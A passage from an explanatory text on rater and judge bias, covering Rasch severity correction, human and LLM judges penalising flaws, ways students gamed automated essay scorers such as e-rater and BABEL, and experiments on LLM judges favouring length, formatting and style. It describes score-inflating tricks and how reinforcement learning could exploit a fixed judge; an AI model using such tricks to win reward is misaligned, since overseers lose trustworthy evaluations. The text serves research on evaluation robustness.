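Examiners have a well-developed correction for severity. In 1989 John Linacre set out the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as the joint result of several "facets", such as the writer, the task and the rater. In the notation of Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, simplified to one scale for all tasks, it is

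$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k.$$

$P_{nijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives writer $n$ the score $k$ on task $i$, and the left side compares it with the probability of the next score down. $B_n$ is the writer's ability, $D_i$ the difficulty of the task and $C_j$ the severity of the rater. $F_k$ is the difficulty of the step from score $k-1$ to score $k$, which accounts for scales where a top mark is very hard to get.

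Suppose Ana and Ben each write several essays, which raters score from 0 to 3. Ana averages 1.5 and Ben 2.0. Ben's rater has average severity ($C = 0$), but Ana's is severe ($C = 1$). The tasks have average difficulty ($D = 0$), and the three steps have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.

When $B - D - C = 0$, the model gives probabilities of 13, 37, 37 and 13 percent for the scores 0 to 3, for an average of 1.5. That matches Ana's result, so Ana's ability must be 1 to offset the rater's severity. With a rater of average severity, $B - D - C$ would be 1, and the probabilities would be 2, 15, 41 and 41 percent, for an average of 2.2. This is Ana's adjusted score, which Winsteps' *Fair average* calls the "fair average." Ben's stays at 2.0, so Ana moves ahead.

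The model can estimate severity only if there is overlap between raters. If Ana's rater shared no essays or writers with anyone else, even indirectly, low marks could equally mean that the rater was harsh or the writers were weak. With enough overlap, the adjustment removes much of what the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) calls the "luck of the draw", the unfairness of getting a severe rater when someone else gets a lenient one.

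The adjustment can't remove a bias that all raters share. If every rater gives writer $n$ a bonus of $bT_n$ for style, the right side of the equation becomes

$$(B_n + bT_n) - D_i - C_j - F_k.$$

The data depend only on the sum in brackets, so the model counts the bonus for style as ability. The severity term $C_j$ does not absorb the bonus, because it measures how a rater differs from other raters, and here they all give the same bonus. The model's checks for odd scores also miss the bias, and if one rater lacked it, they would flag that rater instead.

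A designer who suspects that a feature biases raters can add it to the model as another facet. For example, if raters score the same responses in handwriting and in print, the model can estimate the effect of format separately from ability. This requires an experiment and works only for features that someone thought to vary.

### Crowd workers, experts and language models on flawed answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared human raters with LLM judges on the same kind of text that revision pipelines produce. Wu and Aji took 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer, covering six types at lengths of about 50 and 100 words. One type was correct, and three others had one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while a major error might be advice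 to drink ten cups of coffee a day against stress. For the last two types, GPT-4 imitated English learners who made spelling or grammatical mistakes but no factual ones. Wu and Aji then checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit.

The raters were 377 American crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries (the "experts"), GPT-4 and Claude-1. They chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent against the other player. This table shows how many points lower each flawed answer was rated than the correct 100-word answer.

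| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |

The columns have different scales because people called more ties than the models did, which narrows the spread of ratings, so it is safer to compare flaws within a column than across columns. Crowd workers deducted almost twice as much for brevity as for several major errors, and the experts did the reverse. The two models penalized major errors more than brevity, but they penalized bad grammar most.

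Crowd workers rated a long answer full of major errors (1025) above a short correct one (970). GPT-4 did not, but it rated a long answer with several minor errors (1206) above the short correct one (1096). The experts rated these last two answers almost equally.

Some of the penalty for brevity may be justified, since a 50-word answer contains less information and the models' instructions listed level of detail as a criterion. The expert figures come from only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Both models are long out of date, so the last two columns are a poor guide to current judges.

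Wu and Aji then asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language, much as Peer and Babad had asked separately about learning. GPT-4 now rated the short correct answers (1158) far above the long ones with several minor errors (993) for accuracy. The change did little for crowd workers, who gave short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955. A separate question helps only if the rater has noticed the problem. Dr. Fox's listeners could easily tell that he had taught them nothing, but raters need knowledge or a search to spot a wrong number.

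Asking raters to score accuracy separately did not eliminate the halo effect. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 deducted 182 points from answers that had bad grammar but no factual errors, and the experts deducted 140 points from correct answers because they were short.

### What a trained scorer inherits

A reward model trained on such choices learns the preferences that raters share. The crowd workers' choices put long answers with major errors 55 Elo points above short correct ones. The Elo system and the Bradley-Terry model use the same formula on different scales, so this gap corresponds to a reward difference of 0.32. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly would give the long answers the higher reward despite their errors. Hiring more crowd workers of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.32 more precise but would not remove the bias.

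Personal tastes do less damage than shared ones. If one rater likes jokes and another dislikes them, their choices push the reward model in opposite directions, and with enough data it learns the average. A shared preference isn't offset in this way. Researchers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts human choices kept out of training, but this can't reveal the bias because those choices contain the same preference. Votes on public leaderboards and human ratings of model-revised essays may have the same problem when researchers use them as a standard of quality.

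Examiners usually respond to rater error by training raters in a common standard and then checking that they agree. The Council of Europe's chapter describes this approach as strongly limited in many cases and cites evidence of substantial systematic error in raters' judgments. Training can bring raters' personal standards closer together, but raters who agree can still be wrong, and training them in a standard that rewards polish would give them all the same bias. Training against a specific bias is more promising in principle. Russell and Tao designed a session that explains why handwritten and printed essays receive different scores and lets raters practice on both, but such training is possible only after an experiment has found the effect.

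Unlike adding more raters, choosing raters who check facts changes the preference they share. The gap between Wu and Aji's crowd workers and experts suggests the effect can be large, even though the experts did not specialize in the subjects of the questions. But each expert needed about 20 minutes for ten comparisons, so one pass through all 5,280 would have taken about 176 hours.

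## Gaming automated essay scorers

Testing companies have used software to grade essays for decades because human readers are slow and expensive. Students have a strong reason to find out what the software rewards, and tutors are paid to tell them. Essay scoring therefore offers the longest record of how writers adapt to an automated judge.

### Measurable stand-ins for quality

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade in December 1964. Computers of the time could not tell whether a student had good ideas or chose words well. Page calls such intrinsic qualities "trins" in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. His program instead measured "proxes", countable features that tend to accompany trins. For example, the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for apt word choice.

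In the first trial, at least four teachers graded each of 272 school essays. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program measured 30 features, or "proxes", and a regression found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' grades. Average word length correlated 0.51 with the grade, the number of commas 0.34 and essay length 0.32. All 30 proxes together correlated 0.71. In a stricter test, the program graded 138 essays it had not been fitted to. Under the heading "Which one is the computer?", Page printed the correlations among the grades of the program and four human judges. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes.

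The program largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence would make the essay unreadable but would not change the average word length or the number of commas. Yet the 30 counts predicted teachers' ratings of "ideas or content" (0.72) about as well as their ratings of style (0.73). Perhaps students with good ideas also tend to use longer words and more commas, or perhaps a teacher's impression of one quality influenced the rating of the other, a halo effect. Either explanation would let a program predict the rating for ideas from punctuation without implying that adding commas improves the ideas.

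### How e-rater calculates a score

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE for graduate school applicants and the TOEFL for learners of English, has used a program called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, describe a version with a small set of features and a single scoring model for all the questions in a test. The score is a weighted sum,

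$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

where each $x$ is a feature of the essay and a regression on human-graded essays supplies the weights $w$. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features. They include errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, the variety of sentences, the sophistication of the vocabulary, and the essay's organization and development.

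Some of e-rater's features measure less than their names imply. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at MIT and a persistent critic of automated scoring, explains how e-rater calculated them. The vocabulary score depended on how rare and how long the words were. Organization was the number of discourse elements, roughly the paragraphs, and development was their average length. Multiplying those two numbers gives the length of the essay, so a writer could raise at least one of them by writing more.

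### High agreement on ordinary essays

On essays from real examinations, e-rater agrees with human readers about as well as the readers agree with each other. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, tested a model that ignored the vocabulary specific to each topic. On the GRE task that asks for an opinion on an issue, its scores correlated 0.79 with one reader's, while two readers' scores correlated 0.74 with each other. On the task that asks students to evaluate an argument, the figures were 0.76 and 0.79.

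A program's scores can correlate more closely with a human reader's than a second reader's do, even if the program is no better at judging essays, because the second reader's scores contain much more random error. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.74 and their errors are independent, a perfect measure of whatever they agree on would correlate with either reader's scores at $\sqrt{0.74}$, or about 0.86.

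More importantly, the correlation can't show why the scores agree. Suppose readers grade only on ideas, a scorer measures only vocabulary, and quality of ideas and vocabulary correlate at 0.8 among ordinary students. The scorer's grades will then correlate with the readers' at 0.8, which looks excellent. But if a student memorizes rare words and raises the vocabulary measure by two standard deviations, the predicted grade rises by 1.6 standard deviations while the ideas stay the same. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the books on their shelves, which usually works but fails when an interior decorator has bought the books by the foot.

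Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani also found that adding two features for topic vocabulary barely improved the predictions. They concluded that content had not mattered much to the human readers. But readers could have cared about content and produced the same result if students who wrote good content also wrote good sentences, since the extra features would then add little new information. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, argues instead that agreement is high because testing companies train human readers to score like the software, for instance by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate.

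### Experts try to mislead the scorer

ETS tested e-rater on essays written to exploit it. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues gave volunteers a description of the program, including the cue words it looked for. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing specialists. The researchers asked them to write two essays for each GRE question they received, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, graded the essays on the usual six-point scale.

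Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 got a higher score from e-rater than from the readers, 20 of them by at least one point and three by at least three points. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did so. On all 63 essays, the readers' scores correlated 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated only 0.42 with one reader's and 0.37 with the other's. The program was an earlier version than the one Attali and colleagues tested, so the drop from their figures is only a rough guide to the effect of gaming. The readers' agreement with each other is better evidence, because it shows that the essays were not especially hard to grade.

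Repetition produced the largest gaps. Some writers pasted the same paragraphs several times, and others reworded the opening sentence of a paragraph and reordered the rest. Rambling or illogical essays also scored well if they had complex sentences and words relevant to the topic. NCTE adds that e-rater gave its highest score to some essays that simply agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyze, and scored essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions too low.

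ETS closed the most obvious loophole. Powers and colleagues note in a 2014 summary that later versions of its scorer flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human readers.

### Substituted words and memorized text

Few students have a linguist's knowledge of the scorer, so ETS also tested a trick that a student could learn. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) had a program replace up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. According to Cahill and colleagues' account, 80 to 90 percent of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and a student who had memorized a longer list could use far more. The experiment shows that replacing a few words seldom changes the score, but it didn't test the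 effect of replacing more.

Test takers may be able to raise their e-rater scores by memorizing whole passages. Ramineni and colleagues (2012) analyzed more than 750,000 essays in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*. They found that e-rater scored issue essays from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. Other ETS researchers, quoted by Perelman, point to Chinese coaching schools where students memorize large chunks of text. A human reader may recognize such text as slightly off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and organization. Nobody tested this explanation by identifying the memorized essays, and it can't account for every gap, since e-rater also scored African American test takers' argument essays up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human readers did.

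Because of these differences, ETS decided to use e-rater on the GRE only to check a human reader. If the two scores were within half a point, the human score was final. Otherwise, a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. An ETS web page that Perelman consulted in 2020 describes a different rule, under which e-rater's score counts for half when it is close to the reader's. Both rules protect against large errors, but under the later one, if e-rater slightly overrates an essay, part of the excess remains in the student's score.

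Coaching now often relies on templates, which are essays with blanks for the topic. A tutor's blog post, TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*, explains how one works. If students can defend almost any opinion on grounds of health, they memorize a topic sentence about physical health and insert the question's topic.

### Measuring how far a score can be pushed

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a standard way to test scorers for such weaknesses. An ETS patent filed that year, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, sets out the calculation. A program takes $N$ real responses $R_1,\dots,R_N$, applies the same transformation $s$ to each, and has the scorer grade both versions. The susceptibility is the average change in score:

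$$\text{lift}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\big].$$

If the transformation adds nothing of value, for example by pasting in a second copy of the response, any positive lift is undeserved. In the linear model of a biased judge, that lift equals $b$ times the change in style.

Higgins and colleagues tested three scoring engines on ten questions. They repeated each response up to two extra times, inserted up to 30 words from the question, and inserted up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. They tried these tricks alone and together, and recorded the combination that worked best on each question. On four of the ten, one engine's average score rose by more than a point. Repetition alone raised that engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average, so testing tricks one at a time can miss most of an engine's vulnerability. All three engines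 gave some credit for words from the question, which a student can copy without knowing the answer.

The engines differed a great deal. According to Cahill and colleagues, Higgins and Heilman found that knowing a scorer's design and configuration was not enough to tell how vulnerable it was. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, also found short-answer scorers surprisingly vulnerable to adversarial input, and warned that students might write irrelevant answers hoping for partial credit.

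### BABEL's nonsense essays

Defenders of automated scoring replied to the ETS challenge that experts could fool the software but students could not. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates spent four weeks building the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) to fool the software with a program less intelligent than any student. BABEL takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

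The team submitted BABEL essays to an ETS practice website where e-rater alone graded GRE essays. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman lists the results for 38 essays, none of which scored below 4 out of 6.

| e-rater's score | Number of essays | Shortest and longest (words) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 481–536 | 499 |
| 5 | 18 | 558–998 | 878 |
| 6 | 16 | 896–998 | 975 |

The essays are an unusually clean test of how length affects scores, because they are all equally meaningless. Perelman made the longer ones by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. Every essay under 540 words scored 4, and every essay that scored 6 had nearly 900 words or more. Top-scoring essays received automatic comments from the site crediting them with a "clear and insightful position on the issue". E-rater did not score one further essay because,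 at 1,071 words, it was over the limit.

Jones had already looked for patterns in the mistakes of another scorer, WritePlacer Plus, and found that the weak essays it scored highly tended to be long.

### The dispute over the BABEL detector

Cahill and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new measures of grammar and coherence gave somewhat lower scores, but the scores did not change on a task that asks students to compare two sources.

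They then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones with similar scores, using the features that e-rater already calculated. In a test on 41,260 new essays, it classified every one correctly. BABEL's vocabulary was so extreme that its scores on that feature did not overlap with students' at all, which makes the perfect result less surprising. In a weighted sum, more rare words always add points, even at levels that no student reaches, but the classifier could learn that such levels are a sign of something wrong.

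A detector also has to avoid flagging real students' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from actual examinations. They report 76 flagged essays in their abstract, but the counts for the five tasks in their table add up to 90, or about one in 4,800. Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 the lowest score, and given one a 2. These false alarms do little harm, since a flag only sends the essay to another reader.

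Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, since no student can run BABEL in an examination room. BABEL was meant to expose a method that students could learn, which is to pad their essays and memorize long words, and he thought the detector would almost certainly miss essays written that way. He also pointed out that the newer version of the scorer still gave the nonsense moderate to high scores, whether or not it was flagged. The detector recognizes the output of one generator, but the scorer still can't follow an argument.

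Cahill and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They called BABEL an extreme case that no student was likely to reproduce, said that their detector addressed only one strategy, and recommended work on features that capture meaning. They had also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between pairs of words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from real ones fairly well on four tasks, but the two sets of scores overlapped considerably on the comparison of sources.

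Neither side measured how much an ordinary student can gain from a diluted version of BABEL's method, and the question remains in dispute. Bejar and colleagues' small substitutions suggest the gain is small, while the gap in scores for essays from China suggests it is larger. Perelman's 38 essays show that e-rater could not recognize meaningless writing, but they don't show that a student could get away with it on the real GRE. There, a human reader would give gibberish a low score, and the disagreement with e-rater would bring in a second reader.

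### Templates in an English test

Template essays are a more realistic problem than BABEL, because students actually submit them. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied the Pearson Test of English, which can affect access to jobs, universities and residency. Websites and social media accounts offer test takers templates and promise a high score. A typical template has paragraphs of advanced vocabulary and linking phrases, with a few gaps for the topic.

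People find templated essays hard to identify. When two human raters labeled each of 4,000 responses as templated or not, they agreed on 77 percent. Given how often each label occurred, they would have agreed on 59 percent by chance, so agreement beyond chance was modest (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Some test takers mix memorized text with a lot of their own writing, and raters differ over how much memorized text is too much. Raters also tend to give a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognize it only after reading several nearly identical essays.

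Pearson's detector measures how much text in each response matches neither the question nor a list of known templates. In a test on 106 responses, it flagged 32 of the 55 that human raters had labeled heavily templated, and none of the others. The researchers chose a threshold that favored missed cases over false accusations, but some misses occurred because the template was not on the list.

After Pearson released the detector, the share of responses it caught fell steadily as test takers moved to new templates. The researchers found influencers telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed". Each update to the detector raised the share it caught for a while, until the advice changed again. Samant and colleagues don't publish the actual rates.

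Some of the advice to candidates improved. Online videos increasingly warned that a template was not enough, and that candidates had to address the question and write whole phrases in correct English. Blocking an easy way to raise the score made some useful work worthwhile, as economic models of effort predict. It is much less clear how many candidates followed the advice.

### Essay scoring with large language models

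Scorers based on large language models can respond to meaning, and the newest evidence suggests that this removes several old weaknesses. Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer for short written answers about workplace skills such as collaboration in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* GPT-5-series models check each answer for specified behaviors, and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 real answers and rescored them.

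| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Second copy of the whole answer added | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested added | 3.09 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental added | 3.28 |
| Answer paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

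Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77 percent longer without changing the average score, and duplicating the text lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with a 2025 test of a transformer-based scorer, a neural network without this design, in which duplicating the text changed the average score by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Spelling errors also had little effect on their own scorer. Randomly altering 30 percent of the characters lowered scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is appropriate for a test that isn't meant to measure spelling.

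The stock sentence still raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations, and the spread of scores shrank, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. The sentence may deserve a little credit because it describes a sensible attitude. The answers to the wrong question are more worrying, because they kept about two thirds of their points above the minimum when the new question tested the same skill. A memorized general speech about collaboration might therefore do reasonably well on any question about collaboration.

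Walsh and Ivan work for the company that sells the test, and they studied only one scorer, using alterations they chose in advance. A more demanding experiment would have people study the scorer and look for its weak points, as in the ETS challenge, or have another language model search through thousands of stock sentences.

### From students to models in training

A model trained against a judge is in much the same position as a student facing e-rater. The judge usually stays the same throughout training, so exploiting a weakness that raises scores once will keep raising them. Headings and confident phrasing can substitute for quality, as rare words can in essays scored by e-rater. Developers usually evaluate a judge by measuring its agreement with people on answers that nobody wrote to please it, so this evidence has the same defect as e-rater's high correlations. Agreement on answers from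 late in training would be better evidence.

BABEL's nonsense essays are a poor guide to how current judges can be gamed. The older scorers could not interpret an essay's meaning, whereas a current language model can usually distinguish an argument from nonsense, although some GPT models have rated nonsense prose highly. An answer that exploits a current judge is more likely to resemble the decorated one about the €50 coat, which is coherent but gives the wrong price.

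Training also finds weaknesses far more thoroughly than students can. A GRE candidate takes the test a few times and learns little from each score, so strategies spread slowly through tutors and rumor. Reinforcement learning can use the judge's score on each of a large number of answers. If a sentence were worth 0.16 standard deviations, a training run would reinforce it each time it appeared in a higher-scoring answer, without anyone having to notice that it worked, while a student might not bother to memorize it. A human also reads every GRE essay and can stop a mistaken score from counting, but many training runs use the judge's score without a human check.

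## Controlled tests of what language-model judges reward

Researchers can test an LLM judge much as Higgins and colleagues tested essay scorers, by altering one surface feature of a text, keeping its claims and reasoning fixed, and checking whether the score changes. A language model can now write the altered versions in any style a researcher can describe.

### Correlations in ordinary text

Collecting ordinary texts and checking which features go with high scores takes less work than running a controlled experiment, but the results are harder to interpret. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. They searched the abstracts for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. On average, ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to abstracts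 with such a phrase in all four of the assessment's broad subject groups. ChatGPT may have rewarded the phrases themselves, but Kousha and Thelwall point out that articles that claim to be novel may also be more novel than others. An experiment could test whether the phrases raise scores by adding a novelty claim to an abstract, changing nothing else and having ChatGPT score it again.

Ordinary preference data can also hide a judge's bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4 Turbo compared answers that were identical except for exclamation marks, it preferred the version with them 80.5 percent of the time. Yet in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, exclamation marks appeared in 22.5 percent of the preferred answers and 24.0 percent of the rejected ones. The instructions may explain the difference, since UltraFeedback had GPT-4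 rate four qualities separately, including honesty and truthfulness. Weaker models may also have used more exclamation marks and had their answers rejected for other reasons.

### Length

Most of the evidence about length is correlational, because length is hard to change without changing content. Zhang and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own, the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words and those it rejected averaged 239. The preferred answers may have been longer only because better answers needed more words.

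The correlation between verbosity and better labels even changes direction between datasets, so favoring verbose answers can raise a judge's score on one dataset and lower it on another. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 LLM judges compare the answers in each pair on 87 attributes, such as verbosity, clarity and correctness. In Nectar, whose labels come from an AI, the more verbose answer had the better label 79 percent of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, whose labels depend partly on correctness, the figure was 27 percent.

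*AI is Misled by GenAI* comes closer than *JudgeProfile* to showing what happens when someone pads an answer, which *JudgeProfile* can't show. The researchers gave a creativity test to seven language models and 30 people, and four automated scorers rated the models' answers more original than the people's by a median of 1.46 standard deviations. When the researchers reworded the models' answers to be less verbose but kept the core ideas, the gap fell to 0.80, so nearly half of the models' lead came from wording. These scorers were specialized creativity measures, two of which only calculate distances in meaning, and general LLM judges may behave differently. For instance, the GPT-5-based scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested did not reward padding.

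Rewording also helps separate self-preference from real quality. A judge that rates its own answers highly may be overrating them, or the answers may be better. If a neutral rewording lowers the judge's score but leaves independent ratings unchanged, the judge was rewarding its own style. The creativity scorers had not written any of the answers, so their result suggests a broader preference for the style of machine-written text.

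### Formatting

Formatting is easy to test with the content held fixed, because researchers can remove bold type, for example, without changing any words. Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven small open models, selected those with a particular formatting feature, and paired each with a copy that lacked it, which gave 200 pairs per feature. They counted a tie as half a win, so an unbiased judge would give the originals a 50 percent win rate. This table shows the originals' win rate, in percent, with each of five judges: GPT-4 Turbo and four smaller open models trained to judge answers. All five are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current judges.

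| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

All five judges favored bold text, but they disagreed about almost everything else. GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the version with emojis, while FsfairX usually rejected it. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. It favors bold text less than FsfairX does, but favors lists more.

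The percentages show how consistently a judge favors a feature, but not how many points the feature is worth. Since the two answers have the same content, a judge that used bold text only to break ties would score 100 percent without ever choosing a worse answer because of it. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes preferred answers with inferior content because of their formatting, but a few examples can't show how often that happens.

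They also found that very little data can create a format bias. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted every example that contained the format being tested, and trained a reward model on the rest. This model chose the version with a list 51 percent of the time. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in the list, with the list version marked as preferred. The rate rose to 71.5 percent when these pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data, and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. These shares amount to at most about 100 and 500 pairs, since the dataset had no more than 71,600. For bold text, a 0.7 percent share raised the rate from 57.5 to 88 percent.

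A few pairs can have a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ in a single feature, so a reward model can fit the label only by rewarding that feature. A revision pipeline could produce such pairs by accident if its reviser often adds a list and changes nothing else.

### Style against substance

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a judge's stylistic preferences matter when style and substance conflict. The researchers took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to prepare 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, making the idea wordier, more visionary or more certain, or stressing its novelty or practical value. Others changed the substance by adding useful information, introducing a logical flaw, or removing the supporting content to leave a "hollow" idea. A third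 group combined changes to style and substance. Judges scored every variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity.

Ji and colleagues use three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average size of the difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a simple paraphrase:

$$\text{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})\,\big|.$$

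The published SBI formula subtracts the score of a plain version from both terms, and the subtractions cancel out. The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the stronger idea gets the higher score, for example when a plain version is compared with a flawed one. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the same share for pairs in which the stronger idea is plain and the weaker one has persuasive packaging. A good judge has a low SBI and a high SRR and AWR.

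The four general-purpose judges averaged an SBI of 0.57, an SRR of 50 percent and an AWR of 55 percent when they scored the ideas without help. The table shows each judge's results, averaged over three settings with different amounts of background literature. The second figure in each cell is the result with a style extractor, which Ji and colleagues developed as a remedy.

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
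|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |

"Style wins" describes Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, much better than the other models. Without Llama, the average AWR would be 70 percent. Even the low rates need careful interpretation, because both SRR and AWR count a tie as a failure. A judge that gave every idea the same score would get zero on both, so a rate of 50 percent does not correspond to random guessing. OpenReviewer, a specialized reviewing model, came close to giving every idea the same score when it had a fixed set of background papers. Its SBI was only 0.08, but its SRR and AWR were both zero.

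The SBI doesn't show whether a style raises or lowers the score, and it counts random error as bias. A judge with no preference for any style would still have an SBI of about 0.56 if each score contained independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point. Some of the score differences may also be justified. Style affected clarity scores most, by 1.19 points on average, and a wordy or grandiose rewrite may really be less clear. Annotators who checked 320 of the rewrites against their sources found that 93 percent kept the scientific substance and 91 percent were of equal quality.

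Even so, restyling can affect which ideas get chosen. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas before and after a change of style, 15.9 percent of the top 30, or about five ideas, changed. Giving the judges titles and abstracts of up to 50 related papers did not solve the problem. The average SBI fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but the SRR also fell, from 54 to 44 percent.

The style extractor is a small model that reads an idea before the judge does and writes a note for the judge. The note names the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral, and lists features the judge should not reward, such as elaborate wording. To train the extractor, Ji and colleagues gave a judge ideal notes and recorded its scores. They then adjusted the extractor, without changing the judge's parameters, so that the extractor's notes led the same judge to similar scores.

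With the extractor, all four judges became better at recognizing substance, and their average AWR rose from 55 to 90 percent. The improvement in SBI is less convincing. The average fell from 0.57 to 0.50 only because of large drops for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. The two judges that had been least sensitive to style became more sensitive to it. It is also unclear how well the extractor would handle styles outside the benchmark.

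Simpler methods did worse. Prompting the judges to consider style barely changed the averages. When a large language model, rather than the extractor, wrote the notes, the AWR rose to 85 percent, but the SBI also rose, to 1.00, which Ji and colleagues call over-correction. The decorated idea is always the weaker one in the adversarial pairs, so a judge could get every pair right by deducting points for decoration, and a high AWR is reassuring only if the SBI is low.

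### Confident tone

The correlations for confidence seem contradictory. In Cao and colleagues' data, the more assertive answer was labeled better 64.9 percent of the time, but the answer with more qualifications was also labeled better 64.6 percent of the time.

The judges only reported which answer was more assertive or more qualified, so neither figure describes how they voted. Cao and colleagues then compared that answer with the label from the original dataset, which could reflect a human vote, an AI's opinion or a benchmark's criteria. They used only pairs in which a judge named the same answer after the order was reversed. This left about half of the pairs for each attribute, though not necessarily the same pairs for both.

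A good answer can also be both assertive and qualified. It might state firmly that the coat costs €48 and add that this assumes the shop doesn't round its prices. Signs of doubt had a weaker link with better labels, at 55.7 percent for expressions of uncertainty and 54.3 percent for hedging. The figure for calibration, meaning how well an answer's confidence matches its reliability, was 75.2 percent.

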